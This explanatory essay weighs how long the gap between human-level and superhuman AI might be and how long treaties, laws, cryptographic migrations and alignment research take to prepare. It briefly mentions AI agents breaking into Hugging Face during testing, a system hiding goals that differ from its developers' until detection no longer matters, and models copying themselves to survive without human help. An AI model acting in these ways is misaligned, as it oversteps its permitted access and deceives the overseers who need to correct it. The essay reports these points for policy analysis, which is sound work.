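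|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 percent longer | 13.6 months | 75 months | 0.3 times the original |
| 1 | The same | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | The original |
| 1.4 | 24 percent shorter | 15 days | 17 months | 12 times the original |

With an *r* of 0.8, the software doubles nine times in a little over six years, making it 512 times better. Progress slows during that time, but it could still carry AI far past human level before a government had finished a slow response. In this model, an *r* below 1 rules out an explosion but doesn't guarantee a long gap.

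Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, studied the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which is close to the last row of the table. The pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about 17 months, so AI would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. If β is 1, the tenfold rise would take about 31 months with an *r* of 1.2 and about nine months with an *r* of 1.9.

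The central estimates of *r* are quite uncertain. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so *r* could easily be below 1 in the first two.

Progress could also be much faster than this schedule, which starts at today's pace and leaves out the huge increase in labour that full automation might bring at once. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI system needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. From those figures, Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, while leading companies now employ thousands of people. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems. If the extra labour cut the first doubling to one month, the tenfold acceleration would take less than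 four months.

Forecasters have been more cautious about predicting an acceleration. METR (2025) reported a survey about growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that this growth would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Both groups have since tended to underestimate AI progress, so these figures may be too low.

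### What could slow the loop

The model includes diminishing returns through β. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. It is unclear whether Ho and Whitfill's data measure this effect properly in AI.

The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for doubt because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, even though some of them would duplicate each other's work. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1 because of this duplication, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains. If λ is really 1 and β is still 1.01, *r* is just below 1 and the acceleration disappears. If both numbers are too high but their ratio is right, the pace still rises tenfold, but it takes about 23 months. We can't determine from the published estimates which case is more likely.

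Other errors could make estimates of *r* too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could be inaccurate if many contributors worked in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly in the years they studied, so they may have credited software with progress that needed bigger computers. That would make their estimate too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low.

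Computing power could by itself limit AI progress, because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much. Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, but researchers already make some successful predictions from very small experiments and might get better at it.

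More computing power could also shorten the gap, even without an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on it 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these make effective compute grow about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Even if spending stopped growing, the cost of running a given system would fall by about three-quarters each year. Work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. So if the first human-level AI were too expensive to run in large numbers, that might soon change.

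The gain in ability from the extra computing power is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues think ability could grow in proportion to effective compute, and therefore exponentially, or that each equal step in ability could require several times more compute than the last. In the second case, the gap could last a long time even if computers kept improving at the same rate.

Companies may also run short of training data. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming with reinforcement learning, which works there because a computer can check the results. The same method suits much AI research, since an AI agent can change a training program and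 see whether the result improves. Biology is harder because experiments on living things are slow and costly.

Genewein and colleagues think training on data from simulations and real-world interaction may solve the problem fairly smoothly. Ord is more doubtful about fields where nobody can cleanly score an answer. AI might level off there, even with unlimited computing efficiency, and remain worse than people at some kinds of thinking. The gap could then be very short in programming but very long in areas such as judging which policies are wise.

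Some research tasks may be impossible to automate. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, and the rest can't proceed without it, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automation can still cause an explosion if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research, because the human share of the work keeps shrinking and the limit keeps rising. The model shows that an explosion is possible in theory, but there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

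Training runs are another possible limit, because they can take three months or more. In the table's last row, the third doubling takes less than three months. To keep to that schedule, a company would need to get more than one doubling from each run, or improve its models without retraining them from scratch, which companies already do to some extent. Better training methods would also let them reach a given level of ability with less training.

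Ord shows why the time needed to go around the loop, which he calls the generation time, matters so much. Equations like the one above assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, and with *r* above 1 they give infinite progress in a finite time. With the figures Chan and colleagues use, this happens after about 19 months, only two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the room each time.

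In a model where progress comes in discrete loops, it can become infinite in a finite time only if the length of each loop shrinks towards zero fast enough. If successive loops take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, so only finitely many are completed by any given date, and progress up to that date is finite no matter how much each loop adds.

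Even with a minimum generation time, the gap could be short. If every loop took three months and added the square of the current ability level, ability would rise from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year. This example is extreme, and Ord thinks it quite plausible that each loop would instead multiply ability by a similar amount. In that case, growth would speed up while AI was replacing slow human work, settle at a faster exponential rate once loops could get no shorter, and finally level off.

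The length of the gap depends partly on where progress levels off. The best possible algorithms, chips and data each limit progress, and an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. If it stopped soon after human level, the gap could last a long time even though progress had been very fast until then. In an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, but that such an explosion was credible.

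Even people with a company's private data might not know which path they were on. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a system can get better at improving AI for a few generations without causing sustained acceleration. Ord points out that, mathematically, returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will explode. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. He also warns that bigger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

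### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this debate puts too much weight on what happens inside AI companies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on their joint work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated this reasoning in September 2025, describing four stages that each have their own speed limit. Developers create a capability, then build a useful product around it. People then learn to use the product, and finally organisations and laws change. For example, hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models until nearly a year after their release, when GPT-5 began choosing them automatically. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the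 twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff because they think these limits lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they don't expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, and in 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it anyway. Their forecast of slow effects doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

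Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly has some historical support. Sarma and colleagues report that after American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across manufacturing. But companies can distribute software almost instantly, and capable AI might help people adopt it. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

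Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case about the economy, and the small effect of AI on GDP by late 2026 fits it. Their argument gives less reason to expect a long warning interval. They hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. An AI company can also use a new system in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or airlines to adopt it. Its AI could become superhuman while most of the economy is still learning to use much older models.

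### Three gaps and an unclear starting point

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. The gap between human-level and superhuman AI can differ in length at each stage. Suppose a company builds human-level AI in 2030 and superhuman AI in 2032. Businesses widely adopt the first in 2034 and the second in 2037. The effects of the first appear in national productivity figures in 2040, and those of the second in 2045. The gap is then two years in capability, three in deployment and five in effects, and superhuman AI has existed for two years by the time businesses widely adopt human-level AI.

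The relevant gap depends on the danger. A company could lose control of a system it had never released, so the time to prepare safeguards against that is limited to the gap in capability. Job losses mostly follow deployment, which gives governments longer to prepare. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while labour and education policy can follow changes in the economy. In the example, a government that waited for productivity figures before acting on human-level AI would start eight years after superhuman AI first appeared.

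AI's uneven abilities make it hard to say when any of these gaps begins. By late 2026 AI had solved famous problems in mathematics, yet Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's researchers could finish in hours or days. Sarma and colleagues describe a method that scores AI on ten areas of human thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. An average like this can rise steadily without showing when AI reached human level.

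Under some definitions, superhuman AI can arrive before human-level AI. Suppose AI can first do the work of most professions as well as a typical person in 2030, greatly surpasses everyone in those professions in 2033, and can first do every human task in 2036. By Müller and Bostrom's definitions, the gap is three years. If human-level AI instead means AI that can do every human task, it arrives three years after superhuman AI.

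The scale used to measure ability causes a similar problem. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on Elo, the usual rating system for players, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A claim that AI is now improving faster, or is twice as far above human level as before, may therefore depend on the scale used.

AI research is the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate it before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best. By extending recent trends, they tentatively estimate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months. The feedback loop of AI improving AI could then be running while AI was still worse than people at many ordinary jobs. More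 hopefully, they think AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

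## How long does it take to prepare?

The hypothetical example that introduced the time budget allowed one year to make a decision and two to implement it. We can check those numbers against how long past treaties and technology laws took, though institutions might move faster if enough people were frightened.

### Treaties and laws

The table gives times in years for six cases. The cases have no common starting point, so each count starts at a shock, a call for a treaty or a formal proposal.

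| Measure | Clock starts | Adopted or signed | Years to adoption | Rules take effect | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl treaties | Explosion, April 1986 | September 1986 | 0.4 | October 1986 and February 1987 | 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's call for a treaty, October 1996 | December 1997 | 1.2 | March 1999 | 2.4 |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | 2.3 | January 1989 | 3.6 |
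| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | July 2024 (publication) | 3.2 | August 2028 for the last rules | 7.3 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | 3.5 | After a further annex and 60 ratifications | Unknown |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Start of the UN conference, December 1973 | December 1982 | 9.0 | November 1994 | 21.0 |

The starting point matters a lot. If we count from the 1974 hypothesis about CFCs, governments took 13 years to sign the Montreal Protocol instead of 2.3. The table also leaves out failures, because they have no adoption date. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, and three decades later governments still hadn't agreed on one. An average of the six cases would therefore be too optimistic.

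The Mine Ban Treaty is the best example of a fast agreement without a sudden disaster. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa about a year later to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. He bypassed the usual forum in Geneva, which worked by consensus, because any member could have blocked a ban there. 122 countries signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty on human-level AI could hardly proceed without the United States and China, because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

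A treaty can also be in force for years before it achieves its purpose. The Mine Ban Treaty gave each member four years to destroy its stockpiles and ten to clear its minefields, and many members have asked for more time. Rich countries stopped making CFCs, with small exceptions, in 1996, more than eight years after the Montreal Protocol was signed. The Chernobyl treaties could work almost at once because they mainly required governments to share information and offer help.

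### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the closest match to what a government might do about human-level AI, because it is a binding law about the same technology. The European Commission proposed it nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their use, and lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules apply in stages:

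- February 2025: bans on certain practices
- August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models
- August 2026: most other rules, and the start of enforcement
- December 2027: rules for high-risk uses that the law lists, such as hiring
- August 2028: rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them in 2026, about two months before the earlier one.

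One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so the standards turn general duties into requirements an engineer can check. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the delay gave the EU more time but didn't solve the problem, even though Raposo's main complaint is that the law demands too much of high-risk systems.

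The chapter on general-purpose models matters more for human-level AI, and the EU moved faster on it. But the Commission could not fine developers under that chapter until August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. By October 2026, it had not asked for standards for these models and instead pointed companies to a code of practice.

These dates can replace the invented ones in the time budget. If a government takes a year to recognise the problem and then moves as slowly as the EU did on the whole AI Act, the full response takes 8.3 years. If superhuman AI comes two years after human-level AI, the first sign that could justify action has to come more than six years before human-level AI. At the speed of the Mine Ban Treaty, the response takes 3.4 years, so a sign about a year and a half before human-level AI is enough. Officials who can use existing powers may need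 only weeks, as with the American export controls of June 2026.

### Replacing the internet's codes

Safeguards also depend on engineering, and cryptography shows how long that can take. Computers that have never been in contact can agree on a secret key by using mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody had built, could solve the problems behind the most common of these methods. People have therefore known for three decades that they would probably have to replace those methods, but not when.

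Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the deadline as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to move to new codes, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old ones. There will be trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The secrecy period, *x*, matters because an attacker can copy encrypted messages now and read them once the code fails. Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years (*x*), needs 5 years to change its systems (*y*), and uses a code that will last another 12 (*z*). Then *x* + *y* is 15, which is three more than *z*. Records the hospital sends in the next two years are safe because their 10 years will be up before the code fails, but records it sends in the following three years are not. To protect all its records, the hospital would have to finish changing its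 systems within two years, even though the code will last 12.

Past replacements of security algorithms have been slow. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a serious weakness in SHA-1, an algorithm that computers use to check that nobody has altered a file. Major web browsers didn't stop trusting website certificates based on it until 2017, and the US government expects to finish removing it from its own systems by the end of 2030.

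Replacing the codes that quantum computers threaten has followed a similar timetable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidates in December 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. In 2022, President Biden set 2035 as the goal for moving federal systems to new codes. Choosing the codes took nearly eight years, and installing them would take about eleven more if that goal is met. AiSeek's *Anthropic and OpenAI Move AI Safeguard Migration* (2026), an article on a news digest site, says American and British authorities have set a goal of the start of 2031.

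Cryptographers spent much of the eight years trying to break the candidates. One of them, SIKE, had reached the fourth round of the competition when two researchers broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. NIST could have published standards sooner by cutting the testing short, but it might then have chosen a code like SIKE.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They moved the replacement of their own cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Three days before the announcement, the US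 government had urged organisations to speed up the transition. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported this in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

By Mosca's inequality, finishing a migration a year earlier means the old codes have to hold for one year less. If an organisation's data must stay secret for ten years and it changes its codes by the end of 2035, the old ones have to hold until the end of 2045. If it finishes at the start of 2031, they have to hold until 2041, and if it finishes in mid-2027, until mid-2037. The companies gave no date by which anyone could exploit the weaknesses, so nobody outside them can use the announcement to calculate *z*.

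The new date is a promise, and young software companies are probably among the easiest organisations to convert. A bank or a power station with equipment from the 1990s would need longer. But parts of the change can happen quickly when a few companies control the software at both ends of a connection. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that most of the human traffic on its network used the new kind of key exchange. Google had turned it on by default in Chrome only a year and a half earlier.

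Anthropic and OpenAI could set a date a few months away because NIST had already spent eight years choosing replacements to resist a different threat. If AI models had found the same weaknesses in 2016, nobody would have had an agreed standard to move to.

### Estimates for safety research

Nobody has a tested way to align superhuman AI, which means making it reliably do what people intend. In July 2023 OpenAI set out to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into the four-year project. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power, and that OpenAI had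 put products ahead of safety.

The four-year target is weak evidence of how long the research would take. OpenAI had said that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, so it probably based the target on when it would need a solution. The team also broke up too early for anyone to learn whether four years was realistic. Its breakup does show that a schedule can fail for reasons unrelated to how hard the science is.

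In 2026 six researchers recommended taking roughly a decade to develop superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to build it. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. AI Futures Project says the two governments' action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026).

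Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, explained the reasoning in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July. A capable system might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to, so passing a test would not prove that it was safe. Developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design. Safety measures could also take time, much as seat belts add to the cost of a car.

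Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough, and even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that AI researchers could finish the work in a few years, if developers first managed to build ones that were honest and roughly as capable as people, and could run a billion of them at a hundred times human speed.

These statements cover an enormous range. A thousand people working on alignment for a decade would put in 10,000 years of work. Kokotajlo's AI researchers would put in 300 billion years of work in three years, 30 million times as much. Someone could agree with him and still think the problem needed almost any amount of work between those two figures.

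The scenario draws on conversations with experts at AI companies, experience inside OpenAI, tabletop exercises and discussions with policymakers. These sources can help find gaps in a plan, but they can't measure how difficult the problem is. Cryptographers can at least compare a new migration with earlier ones, whereas nobody has ever aligned a system much more capable than people. Researchers who favour halting AI development have suggested that learning to align such a system could take decades. Plan A allows the pause in development to continue if alignment remains unsolved, which is a better response to this uncertainty than choosing a fixed number of years.

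The scenario's political timetable is also demanding. It allows three years from publication in July 2026 to an agreement between rivals, slightly less than WHO's members took to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. Kokotajlo's own median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the agreement in the scenario. A reader of AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, whereas many politicians don't yet see competition with China and the danger of superintelligence as one issue. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

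### A century in a decade

Safety research is only part of what society would have to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would then face a series of hard decisions about new weapons, the concentration of power, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space.

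MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI's contribution can therefore go from trivial to dominant quickly. If it equals 1 percent of the human contribution and grows tenfold a year, it will about match the human contribution after two years and be roughly ten times as large after three. Discoveries would not necessarily come ten times as fast, because some research depends on slow or expensive experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the biggest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in drug development and high-energy physics.

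To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have taken a much riskier course with only twenty-four hours to decide.

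If technology sped up, people would still think and talk at their usual speed and many institutions would keep fixed schedules, so history would not simply turn out the same, only faster. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory committee meeting. This may be one reason the 2020 meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology moved ten times as fast and the EU did not speed up, the 7.3 years of the AI Act would span 73 years of technical progress at today's rate.

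MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems could be left to aligned superintelligence, which would be much better at solving them, but that others can't wait. Some dangers will arrive before trustworthy superhuman advisers do. Institutions also take time to reform, so a government that asks for advice during an intelligence explosion may get an excellent plan that it can't carry out in time. Early decisions, such as who owns what in space, can set precedents that are hard to reverse.

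Agreements to share power have a different kind of deadline, which is the point when one country is clearly ahead. Two countries that each think they might lose a race have a reason to promise the loser a share, but a clear leader has much less reason to sign. Superhuman advisers could probably write a fairer agreement, but they couldn't restore the uncertainty that made both sides willing to accept one.

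This is a strong argument for starting some kinds of work early, but it doesn't show that the work will succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the chip industry across several democratic countries, and beginning to design institutions for problems such as the rights of digital beings. People in 2026 may know too little about those beings to write sensible rules for them. The case is stronger for measures that would help in many futures, such as teaching officials enough about AI so they don't start from nothing in a crisis.

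### Can AI shorten the lags?

AI could speed up both the technology people are preparing for and the preparation itself. It can draft laws, look for compromises that all sides in a negotiation might accept, and check whether companies are keeping their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build and test such tools now, and to remove rules that make it unnecessarily hard for governments to use them.

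The cryptography case offers some support. Anthropic and OpenAI said they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". Codes "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and AI models can make those attempts much faster than a small community of human experts, so a future competition like NIST's might take far less than eight years. AI could also help programmers find and replace old codes.

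However, the same ability helps attackers. Suppose AI cuts the migration time for the hospital that needs ten years of secrecy from five years to two, but also cuts the remaining life of the old code from twelve years to eight. Then *x* + *y* is 12 and *z* is 8, so the hospital is four years short instead of three, even though it migrates more than twice as fast. Similarly, AI makes it easier to prepare for superhuman AI only if it shortens the lags by more than it shortens the warning interval.

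Much of the delay in politics comes from disagreement, which better drafts can't always resolve. WHO's members took 3.5 years to adopt the Pandemic Agreement. If drafting and analysis had taken up a third of that time, and AI had done them instantly, the process would still have taken 2.3 years. AI might also have shortened the rest by finding a better compromise on sharing pathogen samples, but governments would still have had to decide whether to accept it. Kokotajlo expects people with very fast AI assistants to change their societies faster than they do now, but much more slowly than the AI systems could.

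Officials would also need a reason to trust advice from AI. A government deciding whether to restrict a company's most capable model might have to rely on that model to analyse the question, or on a weaker one that could miss something important. Safety researchers have a similar problem. OpenAI's 2023 plan and Kokotajlo's best case both rely on AI systems to do most of the alignment research, so people would first have to align those systems well enough to trust their results.

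## Should action wait for clearer signs?

Safeguards against the dangers of human-level AI could take years to build, which is a reason to start before the signs are clear. But people who start early know little about the systems they are preparing for, so they may build the wrong safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

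By February 2026, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The same tests couldn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more (Anthropic, 2026), but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

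### The case for waiting

Early rules can be wrong even when the people who write them know the technology well. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. One rule called for stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided that the level of this ability it had first considered didn't require those safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision, raises another possible problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He worries that the focus on preventing theft of the models drew effort away from duller security work that protects against many threats.

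A company can correct such mistakes within months, but a bad law may last for decades. Sarma and colleagues point out that large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than start-ups can, and that restrictions on open-source models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules might also block defensive uses of AI or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost that way. Chan and colleagues, who support much more preparation, accept that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one. Delaying AI could also postpone medical cures by years.

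A false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely. It stopped the program after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder, and the head of the agency responsible lost his job. If governments restricted AI at great expense and no disaster followed, people might conclude that the danger had been imaginary, even if the restrictions had prevented a disaster.

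A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a measure costs *C*, and there is a probability *p* of a danger that would cost *L* if nobody stopped it. People who wait for a clear sign pay for the measure only if the danger is real, but there is a probability *q* that the sign comes too late. People who act now always pay, and there is a probability *w* that they have chosen the wrong measure. Acting now has the lower expected cost if

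*p*(*q* − *w*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *p* is 10 percent, *q* 50 percent and *w* 20 percent, acting early is better only if the danger would cost more than 30 times as much as the measure. If *w* is as large as *q*, waiting is better however terrible the danger is. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects a wrong measure later, so it understates the value of early measures that are easy to change. People who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about waiting because they disagree about *q* and *w*.

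### The case against waiting

The AI researcher Stuart Russell compares human-level AI to an alien spaceship. If astronomers saw one due to land in thirty years, he argues, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky repeated the comparison in his 2017 essay and added that anyone who wanted to start later should have a schedule of what to do and how long before the landing to begin each task. He thought someone without a schedule was probably procrastinating.

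Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, a major difficulty that the comparison leaves out. The comparison also supports early thinking better than early restrictions, because thinking takes few resources and rarely does harm if the aliens turn back. But Yudkowsky's demand for a schedule is reasonable, and uncertainty about the date makes a schedule more useful. A law that took as long as the EU's AI Act, 7.3 years from proposal to full effect, would take full effect in spring 2034 if a government proposed it now. Someone certain that human-level AI will arrive at the start of 2047 could wait until autumn 2039. Someone who gives it even a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2034 has to accept that risk, find a faster measure or admit that the best starting date has passed.

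Yudkowsky had seen that people who told MIRI they would donate "next year" often said the same thing a year later. He advised anyone who planned to work on AI alignment later to keep to a schedule, spending a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could and publishing it even if it wasn't good enough.

He also doubted that clearer signs would make institutions behave better. His "law of continued failure" is that a system failing massively and obviously will not suddenly become competent when something prompts it. His example was a country that uses nine-digit numbers as passwords for bank accounts and credit applications. He argued that a country able to correct this after thieves stole a hundred million of the numbers would never have used them that way.

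He evidently meant American Social Security numbers. Shortly before he wrote, the credit agency Equifax disclosed a breach affecting more than 140 million people. Americans still use the numbers to apply for credit, as the law of continued failure predicts. But in 2018 Congress made it free to freeze a credit file, and a freeze makes it much harder for a thief to borrow in someone else's name.

Other institutions have improved more than that. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, outdated British rules allowed it to carry lifeboats for only about half the people on board. By January 1914 governments had signed a treaty that required a place for everyone. The failure was massive and obvious, and one shock was enough to correct it, although the correction was narrow. In July 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland*, which was already top-heavy, capsized in Chicago soon after its owners added lifeboats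 and rafts, and more than 800 people died.

Countries responded differently to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Congress strengthened American drug laws in 1962, even though a cautious official had kept the drug off the American market. Britain had no general system for checking the safety of new medicines before the disaster, but a committee was reviewing them by 1964. West Germany, where a company had developed the drug, did not pass a law requiring full proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976. The American and German cases fit Yudkowsky's view that the institutions most likely to improve are those already doing most things right. Britain and the nuclear operators who reformed after Three Mile Island are exceptions.

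So institutions do not always keep failing. They can correct a fault they have ignored for years, especially when the remedy is as simple as more lifeboats. But nobody yet has a remedy that simple for superhuman AI, so such corrections give little reason to hope that a shock will produce a good response to it.

### Preparing now and acting on a trigger

Governments can also build a measure now and decide in advance what evidence should trigger it. In the earlier example, a response that began only when human-level AI arrived finished two years late. Building the safeguard beforehand would have let the response finish just in time, while instant recognition would have saved only one year.

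In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) propose the most ambitious version of this. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they ever decide to. It would include ways to monitor and control the specialised chips that AI needs. Barnett and Scher expect the world will need to use it, perhaps for decades, but argue that people who doubt this should still want the option. Sceptics could reasonably reply that whoever controls the switch might abuse it.

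Sarma and colleagues look for cheaper preparations. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, they could face dangerous systems without safeguards and have to write rules in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing facilities and monitoring, which it can use in the meantime. But the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, since somebody can always point to a small chance of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful no matter when powerful AI arrives, and saying openly which others depend on a particular date.

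They also suggest triggers for reconsidering plans that assume human-level AI will arrive late, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Whether AI has met the first trigger depends on how strictly one judges it. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI will reach projects of several months in mid-2028, which implies that it would reach projects of several weeks some time in 2027. But Sarma and colleagues don't specify how often AI has to succeed. A lenient judge who accepted a single success on a project with automatic tests would probably say that AI had already met the trigger.

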